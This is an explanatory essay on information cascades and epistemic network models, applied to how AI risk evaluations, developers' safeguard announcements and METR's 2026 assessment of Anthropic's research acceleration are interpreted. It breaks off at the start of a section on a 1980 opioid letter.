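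In 2010 Zollman extended the model so that researchers were unsure about both options, and found the same pattern. He also found that strong initial opinions can protect a group, because people who hold them keep testing after a bad result. Combining strong opinions with sparse communication was worse than either alone, because the group stayed divided for too long. So he recommended temporary diversity.

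### How hard the problem has to be

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings, and the benefit of sparse communication mostly disappeared. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the benefit was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and zero when it worked at least 52.5% of the time.

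When the new treatment works 50.1% of the time, about 46% of batches of 1,000 trials contain fewer than 500 successes, wrongly suggesting that it works less than half the time. That share falls to about 25% when the treatment works 51% of the time, and to about 5% at 52.5%. As the success rate rises, misleading runs long enough to discourage everyone become very rare.

More researchers also help. In groups of 100, the complete network succeeded 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977. Few people would wait about a hundred times as long to gain less than one percentage point. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sparse communication helps only with difficult problems, where there are few researchers, small batches of data and little difference between the options, although they never saw the effect reverse in these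 simulations.

In a different model, which Zollman published with Erich Kummerfeld in 2016, researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. Sparse networks perform better if researchers rarely do this, but complete networks perform better if they do it often. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both effects fade as the problem gets easier. This suggests that making sure somebody keeps testing the unpopular option, and that everyone sees the results, is a better remedy than secrecy.

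In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (2025), Assaad simulated researchers who never stop testing, so an early result can't end their research. Under that condition, sharing raw evidence made groups more accurate, but exchanging only yes-or-no opinions generally made them less accurate than not communicating at all. This fits the cascade models, in which groups also go wrong because people share verdicts without evidence.

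Unlike scientists, officials and the public read results but don't produce any. *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake* (Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers, 2025) extends Zollman's model with a public that sees every result. When nobody was biased towards like-minded sources, denser links between scientists made the scientists more likely to favour the correct theory but the public less likely to. When the scientists were completely isolated, fewer than half of them ended up favouring the correct theory, but the whole public did. This is probably because one scientist's unlucky results couldn't discourage the others, so some of them kept producing data for the public to see.

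In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, Zollman (2025) now says that diversity matters little for easy problems but helps with difficult ones. Public AI benchmarks are easy in this sense, because thousands of people can rerun them as often as they like. Trials with human participants look much harder, because few groups can run them and each trial produces little data. So if early results do end research prematurely, they are more likely to do so in biology than in software.

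### Who pays for the next test

In Zollman's model, researchers use the treatment they prefer and get the data at no extra cost. A real evaluation takes money and time, so Good's theorem about the value of evidence, which applies only to free evidence, doesn't cover it.

Suppose nine teams each have to decide whether a model helps novices enough to need an extra safeguard. The right decision is worth $100,000 to a team and the wrong one is worth nothing. Each team can run its own test, which costs $10,000 and is right 80% of the time, and the teams' errors are independent.

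Write $q$ for the team's confidence in the answer it currently favours, $a$ for the accuracy of the test, $V$ for the value of a correct decision and $c$ for the cost of the test. Without the test, the team is right with probability $q$. If $q$ is below $a$, it should follow the test whenever the two conflict, so it will be right with probability $a$. The test is therefore worth $V(a-q)$, and it pays only if

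$$q \;<\; a-\frac{c}{V} .$$

Here the limit is 0.8 − 0.1, or 70%. A team that is more than 70% confident in either answer should stop testing, even though the test could still change its mind until its confidence reaches 80%.

Without any published result, the teams start at 50%, so a test is worth $30,000 to each of them. If all nine run it at the same time and each is right 80% of the time, an official who goes with the majority is right about 98% of the time.

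Now suppose that an institute first publishes a result that is right 75% of the time. A further test is worth only $5,000 to each team and costs $10,000, so nobody runs one. All nine teams follow the institute, and a quarter of the time they are all wrong. The official's accuracy drops from 98% to 75%. Yet every team is better off, because it now gets $75,000 on average without spending anything, compared with $70,000 after paying for its own test.

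If one team ran the test and shared the result, the result would be worth $45,000 to the nine teams combined, more than four times the cost of the test. But the team that paid would still lose $5,000. In his review, Zollman describes exploration as a public good for this reason, and says that individuals may not do enough of it. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that people are more inclined to follow others when they have to pay for private evidence. Real people may be less calculating than this suggests, since in one experiment that Zollman cites, they bought private evidence too often.

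The published result mainly discourages tests that are about as good as the one that produced it. A test with 95% accuracy would still be worth $20,000 to each team, so a much better study could go ahead. Higher stakes also encourage further testing. If a correct decision were worth $1 million, the 80% test would be worth $50,000, and teams would keep testing until they were 79% confident. The stakes in AI risk are very high, but most of the harm from a man-made epidemic would fall on people other than the researcher deciding whether to run a trial. A government institute has more reason to count that harm, but its budget is limited. *How can we make sound replication decisions* (2025) points out that money and researchers' time for replication are scarce across the sciences.

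### The price of disagreeing

Someone who runs an independent test may hesitate to publish a result that contradicts a famous one. In Scharfstein and Stein's (1990) economic explanation of this kind of caution, agreeing with others makes someone look able, because able people tend to see the same evidence and less able people see noise.

A simple example shows how strong this effect might be. Suppose half of all experts are able. The able ones all see the same clue, which is right 70% of the time, and the rest in effect toss a coin. Two experts give their verdicts honestly, and onlookers later learn the right answer. The table shows the probability onlookers should then assign to the second expert being able.

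| | Second expert was right | Second expert was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 64% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the first | 47% | 20% |

In this example, two able experts never disagree, so any disagreement means that at least one of them isn't able. An expert who agreed with the first verdict and was wrong therefore looks better than one who disagreed and was right. An expert who cares mainly about her reputation would go along with the first verdict, even if her own evidence pointed the other way.

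The example exaggerates, since able experts often see different things and can explain why they disagree. Onlookers who suspect copying should also be less impressed by agreement. And science gives large rewards for overturning accepted results. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens have argued that giving credit to whoever succeeds first encourages some scientists to work on unpopular ideas. So it isn't obvious whether concern for reputation makes scientists conform more or less overall. If it makes them conform more, the group's beliefs probably suffer. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) adds a preference for acting like one's neighbours to a model similar to Zollman's, and this generally makes the group less likely to agree on the truth.

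### Looking for the effect in real research

The standard historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. For about three decades researchers concentrated on stomach acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium that causes most ulcers. Zollman and others blamed the delay on how widely Palmer's result had spread.

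Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked this by analysing the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper. They found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier claims about particular bacteria had failed to replicate, and surgeons had an operation that reduced stomach acid and seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues add that other historical examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find. This seriously weakens the case for Zollman's effect, because ulcers were the usual example.

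The same before-and-after comparison could test the idea in AI risk research. An analyst would count the grants, new trials, replications and studies of rival explanations in the years before and after a prominent evaluation, and do the same for a similar topic without a prominent result, in case interest was already falling. Because new models arrive so quickly, the count should include tests of the same question on newer models as well as repeats of the original test. Even a sharp drop wouldn't prove that anything had gone wrong, since researchers should move on when a good study has answered their question. A drop would be worrying if evidence then emerged, perhaps years later, that the first result was wrong.

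Without figures like these, the claim that a particular evaluation ended research into the alternatives is speculation. For benchmarks, there is some reason to doubt it. In 2026 alone, researchers published studies of three rival explanations for published scores: leaked answers, faulty graders and token budgets that were too small. But benchmarks are cheap to check. Large laboratory trials would be a better place to look for the effect, because a funder who thinks the first trial settled the matter could easily decide not to pay for a second.

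## Whether real people herd as the models predict

The cascade models assume that people weigh other people's evidence correctly against their own. Economists have tested this since the 1990s, mostly by having people guess what is in an urn.

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, introduced the design that later experiments followed. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held two *b*s and one *a*. The experimenters chose an urn at random, and six people took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce to the group which urn they thought it came from. Each person's ball therefore indicated the correct urn two thirds of the time. If the first two guesses matched, the third person should have made the same guess whatever she drew.

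Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues later counted, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, that a cascade formed and lasted until the sixth person in 64% of 45 sequences, and formed but then broke in another 27%. But people whose ball contradicted a cascade refused to join it more than a quarter of the time.

### Longer sequences

Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree and colleagues used sequences of 20 and 40 people, mostly students. They also varied how often each person's own evidence was right.

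| Accuracy of private evidence | People per sequence | Sequences | Sequences with an unbroken cascade | Average number of cascades | Average length of a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 6/9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 6/9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

The standard model predicts that nearly every sequence will produce one cascade that never ends, but only 25 of the 322 sequences did. In the others, cascades formed, collapsed and formed again.

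In 84% of cases, the person who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, and make more of them when a mistake lowers their expected payoff only slightly. Breaking a cascade lowers it only slightly for someone with contrary evidence, and more for someone with matching evidence. Every choice therefore reveals something about the person's evidence, even during a cascade, and the group's beliefs reach the truth in the long run, whereas perfect reasoners would have stopped learning from each other once a cascade began.

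Groups can take a very long time to correct themselves, though. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right only about 21% of the time, and otherwise the group returned to its mistake. Right cascades turned into wrong ones less than 6% of the time, so the group did improve over time.

Better private evidence made cascades much more durable. In an extra session where each person's evidence was right three quarters of the time, 28 of 30 sequences of 20 people had an unbroken cascade. This was a single session, but it suggests that cascades last longest in well-informed groups, which are also more likely to have settled on the right answer.

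### How much people discount what others know

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind to find out when people drop their own evidence and follow others. Someone who wants to be right should do this as soon as their own evidence is more likely to be wrong than right, but the average participant did it only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, people did so 44% of the time.

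These figures probably overstate the bias. Weizsäcker estimated from the data how often each choice would have paid off, so his estimates include chance variation in the draws. If one urn happened to come up unusually often, he in effect expected participants to know that. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also called *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, redid the analysis using the true odds and a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions. They found that the average participant dropped her own evidence once it was 61% likely to be wrong, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. When people should have followed others, they did so 60% of the time and earned 87% of what they could have. When they should have followed their own evidence, they did so 92% of the time.

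Even this smaller bias would change what happens when experts give their verdicts in turn. In the earlier example, Chloe's evidence pointed to no after two experts had said yes, and she should have thought yes was 57% likely. The average participant would have needed 61% to go against their own evidence, so in her place they would have said no and revealed that evidence. When Ana's evidence conflicted with the slightly more accurate public report, she should have thought the report's answer was 51% likely, so the average participant would have ignored the report.

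A report would have to be right about 78.5% of the time before the average participant let it override evidence like Ana's, which was right 70% of the time. If all the experts behaved this way and knew that the others did too, they would reach a long-run accuracy of about 84.5% without a report. A report that was right 80% of the time would lead them all to disregard their own evidence and leave them less accurate.

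In most of these experiments, participants saw other people's guesses, which they might reasonably distrust because a guess can be careless. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) instead let people learn each other's evidence. In Chennai, 500 adults guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. A perfect guess earned 105 rupees, and each ball of error took 15 rupees off. In one round, each participant drew two sets of balls herself. In another, she drew one set and her partner drew the other, and they talked face to face before guessing privately. The partners split the earnings from one randomly chosen guess, so neither had a reason to hide anything.

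Participants' expected earnings rose by 3.31 rupees for each extra ball they drew themselves, but by only 0.57 rupees (82% less) for each extra ball their partner drew.

Poor communication doesn't explain the gap. When the experimenter told participants exactly what their partners had drawn, they still adjusted their guesses 87% less for those balls than for their own. In a second experiment, people sat next to their partners and watched them draw, and the gap was 41%. It was 17% in an online experiment with 4,489 people in the UK and the US, and doubling the stakes didn't reduce it. Most people seemed unaware of the bias. In the online experiment, 77% said they had treated both sets of draws the same, but they still underweighted their partners' draws by 15%.

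The online experiment also suggests that people underweight others' evidence because they overvalue evidence they had to do something to get. People who clicked a button to produce their own draws underweighted their partners' draws by 17% to 19%. When their own draws appeared on the screen without a click, the figure was 4%, which could have been chance.

If the same is true of AI evaluation, a virologist who has spent years watching cell cultures fail won't easily change her mind because of a published score. This may make her own estimate worse, but it helps her colleagues, because her opinion still gives them information that isn't in the report. An official who knows the subject only from reading is probably more easily swayed by the latest result. The evaluators may trust a test too much because they ran it.

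### When people converge too much

People may defer to others more easily when they have only a vague idea of the answer than in an urn experiment, where they know exactly how good their evidence is. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich about geography and crime, including how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in groups of 12 and answered each of six questions five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates for another two, and nothing for the other two. They earned money for being close to the truth but nothing for agreeing.

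Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the spread of the students' estimates but didn't significantly reduce the group's error. Since average individual error equals group error plus variance, the students must have become more accurate on average, even though the group's accuracy barely changed. They also became more confident, and the true answer ended up closer to the edge of the range of their estimates.

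The averages the students saw were often badly wrong, because a few people guessed far too high. The true number of murders was 198, but the average first guess was 838. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to extreme guesses, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues used it as the group's combined estimate, and it was too low on all six questions. Seeing an average that was far too high probably pulled the low guesses up, and the group's error fell slightly, so a misleading public number can help a group that is wrong in the other direction.

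Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann studied a different problem: people may not allow for overlap between their sources. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), participants estimated a number using four messages. Some received four independent estimates. Others received one independent estimate and three messages that each averaged that estimate with a new one. This second group knew how the messages were constructed, so they could have recovered each new estimate by doubling the message and subtracting the first estimate. Many instead treated all four messages as independent.

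Someone who averages the four messages gives the first estimate a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%, which raises her expected squared error by 75%. Some participants showed this bias much more than others, and drawing their attention to the shared estimate had a large effect. People who read about AI evaluations have a harder task, because they often don't know which articles and opinions rest on the same test.

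People also tend to count pieces of evidence when they should weigh them. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) ran the urn game with 55 professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 54 students. In some sessions, one urn held six *a*s and one *b*, and the other held five *a*s and two *b*s. Drawing a *b* favours the second urn by 2 to 1, while drawing an *a* favours the first by only 6 to 5, so one *b* outweighs three *a*s. Participants chose correctly 44% of the time when counting gave the wrong answer, and 81% of the time otherwise. Readers who make the same mistake with AI evaluations would let three weak benchmark results outweigh one good trial.

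In the Chicago experiment, traders sometimes followed other people's mistakes instead of their own evidence, as the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues notes, but they were, if anything, less prone to this than the students. When they should have ignored their own ball, 49% of traders and 61% of students did so, a difference that could be due to chance. In the sessions with uneven urns, 12% of the traders' decisions to join a cascade led them to the wrong urn, compared with 25% of the students'.

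The traders were more willing to follow people who had reasoned well in earlier rounds. The rate at which they joined wrong cascades also fell, from 13% in the first three rounds to 2% in the last three, while the students showed no such improvement. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that professionals herd too much, and it suggests that people can learn whose judgement to trust if they quickly find out who was right.

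### One dominant voice

In the Zurich experiment, every student had the same influence on the others. *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) tested whether it matters who sees whose estimates. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups of 40, in which everyone made an estimate alone and then revised it. In decentralised networks, everyone had the same small number of neighbours and saw their average estimate. In centralised networks, one person was connected to all the others and so had far more influence. A control group saw no one else's estimates.

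In the decentralised networks, the group's average became more accurate even though the estimates became more alike. It improved because people closer to the truth tended to revise less. If everyone had given their neighbours the same weight, the average wouldn't have moved. In the earlier example, five experts estimate 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 when the truth is 12. If the two closest, at 10 and 14, don't move and the others go halfway towards the average, that average rises from 10 to 10.4.

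In the centralised networks, the group tended to follow the central person, and its average was more likely to become less accurate. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) reports that a central member helps only by pulling the average towards the truth. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd.

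A prominent evaluator is in much the same position as the central person, because everyone reads its results but it hears from only a few of its readers. Suppose each of the five experts moves halfway towards a published estimate.

| Published estimate | Distance from the truth | Group's new average | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 9.5 | 6.25 |
| 12 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
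| 17 | 5 | 13.5 | 2.25 |

Publishing an estimate of 17 makes the group more accurate, while publishing 9 makes it less accurate, even though 9 is closer to the truth. The experts were already too low on average, and 9 pulls them lower. Any published estimate between 10 and 18 would help them. If the experts had started out too high, a slightly high estimate would make them less accurate. The effect of an evaluation therefore depends partly on whether the group was too high or too low beforehand, which nobody knows at the time.

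The comparison between an evaluator and the central person is imperfect because Becker and colleagues chose the central person at random, so she knew no more than anyone else. An institute's result deserves more weight than one person's guess because the institute has learned about the model by testing it.

Centralisation can also help. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) argues that the effect of centralisation depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. If a few are extremely high, the plain average can be so far off that one influential person is likely to be closer to the truth. Estimates of AI risk could easily be this skewed, as the wide range for ransomware losses suggests. But using the median or the geometric mean would also reduce the effect of extreme estimates, without making everyone depend on one source.

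### From urns to rare catastrophes

These experiments suggest that a mediocre evaluation is less dangerous than the cascade models imply, because people don't easily give up evidence they gathered themselves. Harm is more likely if most readers have no such evidence and trust the result much more than they should. It is also more likely if they can't tell that later articles and expert opinions rest on the same test. Even then, the result does harm only if it makes the group's beliefs less accurate. Readers who can see which evidence is shared and soon learn the right answer should be much safer.

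Participants in an urn experiment know how likely each answer was at the start, how accurate a draw is and that the draws are independent, and they often learn the right answer within minutes. People who judge the risk of a man-made epidemic don't have these advantages. Suppose one expert thinks the chance of such an epidemic is 1 in 100 per year and another thinks it is 1 in 1,000. Thirty years without an epidemic would favour the lower estimate by only 1.3 to 1, which is weaker evidence than a single ball provides in Anderson and Holt's experiment, so both experts could reach the end of their careers without learning who was right.

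It isn't clear how this lack of feedback affects herding. The Chicago traders could learn whose judgement to trust, but experts on rare catastrophes mostly can't, so they might rely on reputation and follow a famous institute too readily. Authority and group pressure, which Lorenz and colleagues note their experiment left out, might add to this effect. But experts might also hold on to their own opinions even more firmly, because events almost never prove them wrong. None of these experiments asked experts about a rare catastrophe. A more direct test is to ask forecasters for their estimates before and after they see the results of a real trial, as one survey in biology did.

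## When developers publish a decision but not the evidence

In the cascade models, groups reach wrong conclusions because people see one another's decisions without the evidence behind them. AI developers can create this condition when they announce that a model has reached, or might have reached, a capability threshold. The company may have run many tests, but the decision it announces is binary, because the stronger safeguards are either on or off.

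Outsiders learn even less from a decision the developer makes as a precaution. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, and the developer adds safeguards unless its tests rule this out. Suppose also that the tests fail to rule it out 95% of the time when the model can give this help, and 50% of the time when it can't. When the developer adds safeguards, outsiders should raise their estimate from 20% to only 32%.

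Readers might instead mistake the announcement for a positive finding of danger. If an evaluation would produce such a finding for 60% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, they would raise their estimate to 75%. But if the developer decides that the model doesn't need the safeguards, readers should lower their estimate to about 2%. On these figures, a cautious developer's decision to forgo safeguards is much stronger evidence than its decision to use them.

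### Three announcements about biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. These safeguards make it harder to steal the model or get its help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. Its policy required them for any model that had reached the capability threshold or that the company couldn't yet confirm was far enough below it.

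Anthropic had other reasons to act early. It had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but thought later models might need the safeguards, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how it prepared them in advance. Launching early also let the company test and improve the safeguards before it needed them. So the decision probably reflected how ready the safeguards were as well as the test results. Anthropic added that it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

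Anthropic did publish a good deal of evidence. Its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reports results from trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, expert red-teaming, several sets of virology questions, and tests of whether the model could get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The company concluded that it couldn't rule out the kind of uplift that ASL-3 guards against. Readers of the card therefore saw much more than the conclusion, unlike people who only heard about the safeguards.

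The press mostly conveyed Anthropic's uncertainty. Based on an interview with Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that the company wasn't certain the model posed severe bioweapon risks but hadn't ruled it out. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* also reported that Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger, but said Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold. That was slightly too reassuring, since Anthropic had said it didn't know whether the model had passed.

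In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The company uses this label for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this and had chosen to be cautious. ChatGPT agent had scored about the same as o3, an earlier model, on the company's tests of dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI hadn't classified o3 as High.

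Fortune (2025) presented the precaution as a finding, telling readers that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), was similarly definite, but the article said only that the model might raise the risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, did understand the decision as a precaution. Its *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and recommended that approach to other developers. OpenAI soon gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification, in almost the same words.

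On 1 August Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), for a version of Gemini that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. Its claim, weaker than the other two, was that Deep Think may have reached the "alert threshold" for helping people with few resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets alert thresholds on its tests as an early warning that a model may be approaching a "critical capability level", at which it may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. In its report, The Decoder quoted the card's wording correctly, but also wrote that the model "has crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas". A reader could easily have concluded that Deep Think had reached the critical level itself.

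### Why the three companies agreed

None of the companies had claimed to find danger, but their three announcements came within about ten weeks, so an official might reasonably have counted them as three separate findings of danger. How much weight the companies' agreement deserves depends on what caused it.

In a cascade, OpenAI and Google would have followed Anthropic whatever their own tests had found. The comparison with o3 supports this somewhat, because OpenAI treated two models with similar scores differently, and Anthropic's announcement came in between. But OpenAI also cited new risks from ChatGPT agent's wider use and access to a computer terminal, so it had reasons of its own to be more careful. Google's statement fits a cascade poorly, since a company merely copying its rivals would probably have gone as far as they did. Each company could also test its own model, and the urn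 experiments suggest that people give plenty of weight to evidence they gathered themselves.

The companies could have copied each other's safeguards without changing their minds about the danger. Once Anthropic had added safeguards, a rival without them would have looked reckless if anything went wrong. If rivals added safeguards for that reason, outsiders who took each new announcement as fresh evidence of danger would become too alarmed.

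Shared tests could also explain the agreement. Anthropic's tests included LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark that any developer can run, and few specialists are qualified to write virology questions or judge the answers. If the three companies relied on similar tests that measured textbook knowledge more than laboratory skill, all three models would have looked dangerous because of the same flaw in the tests.

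The simplest and seemingly most likely explanation is that the models became more capable at about the same time, though some overlap in the tests may also have contributed. Developers use similar methods and train on similar data. Anthropic was already warning about its next models when it released Sonnet 3.7, before any of these announcements, and Google reviewed Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from its earlier models. But greater capability doesn't show that the models could help a novice make a weapon. When a model knows more biology, it is harder to rule out that risk, even if the extra knowledge is of little use in a laboratory.

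Three kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations.

| Evidence | If there was a cascade | If the companies shared tests | If the models improved together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company records from before the rivals' announcements | Little sign of plans to add safeguards | Plans already under way | Plans already under way |
| Scores on a new test that none of the companies had used | Could go either way | Smaller rise than on the shared tests | Similar rise at all three companies |
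| What a company does when its own tests clear a model | Adds safeguards anyway | Leaves them off | Leaves them off |

Outsiders could run the new test themselves on any of these models that are still available. For the other two, they would need the companies' internal records.

### Anthropic's research speed in 2026

Outsiders can test a released model with their own biology questions, but they have much less evidence for checking a company's claim about how fast its own research is moving. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that it was difficult to rule this out confidently. Its 2025 safeguards had also come with an admission of doubt. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including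 internal tests and a staff survey.

Anthropic later adopted a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to METR researcher Ajeya Cotra's blog post *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress in its AI capabilities at twice the rate of the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI automation must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

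In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was much less clear-cut. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate for that figure, but a reader could just as easily have imagined 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

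METR published this review on 5 November, together with a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence came from an index that combines many benchmark scores.

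| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, including the evidence it couldn't publish | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed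 this person's work.

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public. The earlier version had said that the company "may imminently meet" it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall pace of progress, not on "what we have observed from current models". The day before the announcement, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the announcement is about where the company's research is going.

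### The case for withholding evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety evidence private. Malicious actors could use some of it, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company gives outside evaluators access so that they can publish reasoned conclusions in place of the evidence. It said the redactions in METR's assessment were an attempt to avoid helping other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

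The competitive reason for withholding evidence is also partly a safety reason. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing details that help every laboratory speed up would add to the danger. But a company could use the same argument to hide evidence that was merely embarrassing, and outsiders would struggle to tell which kind of evidence it had withheld. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he also suggested that Congress demand the full version.

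An evaluator is a better substitute for public evidence when there is an agreed method to apply. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice, because other accountants would check them in much the same way. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that research on whether people could lose control of AI has no such methods. Without them, evaluators have to use their own judgement, which others can't correct or improve on without seeing the evidence.

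### What an outsider can still infer

METR's published figures suggest that the redacted evidence supported the public estimate without making it much more precise. METR saw all of that evidence and still wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3. The index alone gave a range about as wide, from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, although the two ranges measure uncertainty in different ways. The comparison fits METR's remark that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

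Outsiders can say much less about the cause of the acceleration. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI. If AI is the main cause, each improvement could speed up the next, whereas a single breakthrough by human researchers might raise the rate only for a while. So outsiders lack most of the evidence that would best help them predict the next few years.

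Some readers have based further estimates on the published figure. Cotra reasoned that AI progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must improve two and a half to three times as fast to double the overall rate. If research depends equally on labour and computing power for experiments, AI must speed up labour by the square of that increase. After allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, she suggested a labour speed-up of about ten times, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If we apply the first two steps to METR's whole range of 1.3 to 3, and assume that AI caused all of the acceleration, the labour speed-up is between about 2 and about 25 times, so a reader who remembers only "ten times" misses most of the uncertainty METR reported.

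Anthropic's threshold statement on its own is harder to interpret than METR's estimate. Outsiders can infer from it that the company privately forecasts fast progress, but a forecast of a doubling next year is compatible with many different speeds today. They also can't tell from the company's incentives how far to trust the statement. False statements in a share filing can bring legal penalties, and meeting a safety threshold invites scrutiny, but rapid progress makes the shares more attractive.

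The statement shouldn't count as independent confirmation of METR's result, because both rely heavily on Anthropic's internal data. The same applies to some earlier warnings from the company's staff. Mowshowitz writes that many people expected advanced AI sooner after reading METR's report, but that he changed his view only slightly, because people inside the laboratories had been warning about this for some time and he had already inferred that their private evidence pointed this way. Someone who had ignored those warnings had good reason to react more strongly to the report. But anyone who had already given them full weight would have counted some of the same data twice if they treated the report as entirely new evidence.

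## How caveats disappear and one study comes to look like many

Readers need to know when two reports share the same data, so that they don't count it twice, and what a study's weaknesses are, so that they can allow for them. Writers often leave out both as a finding passes from a paper into summaries, headlines and policy documents. The best measurements of this come from medicine.

### A letter about opioids

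In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, about 12,000 of whom had received a narcotic painkiller, and found only four documented cases of addiction. The patients took small doses in hospital, and nobody tracked them after they went home, so the letter contained almost no evidence about people who take opioids at home for months or years.

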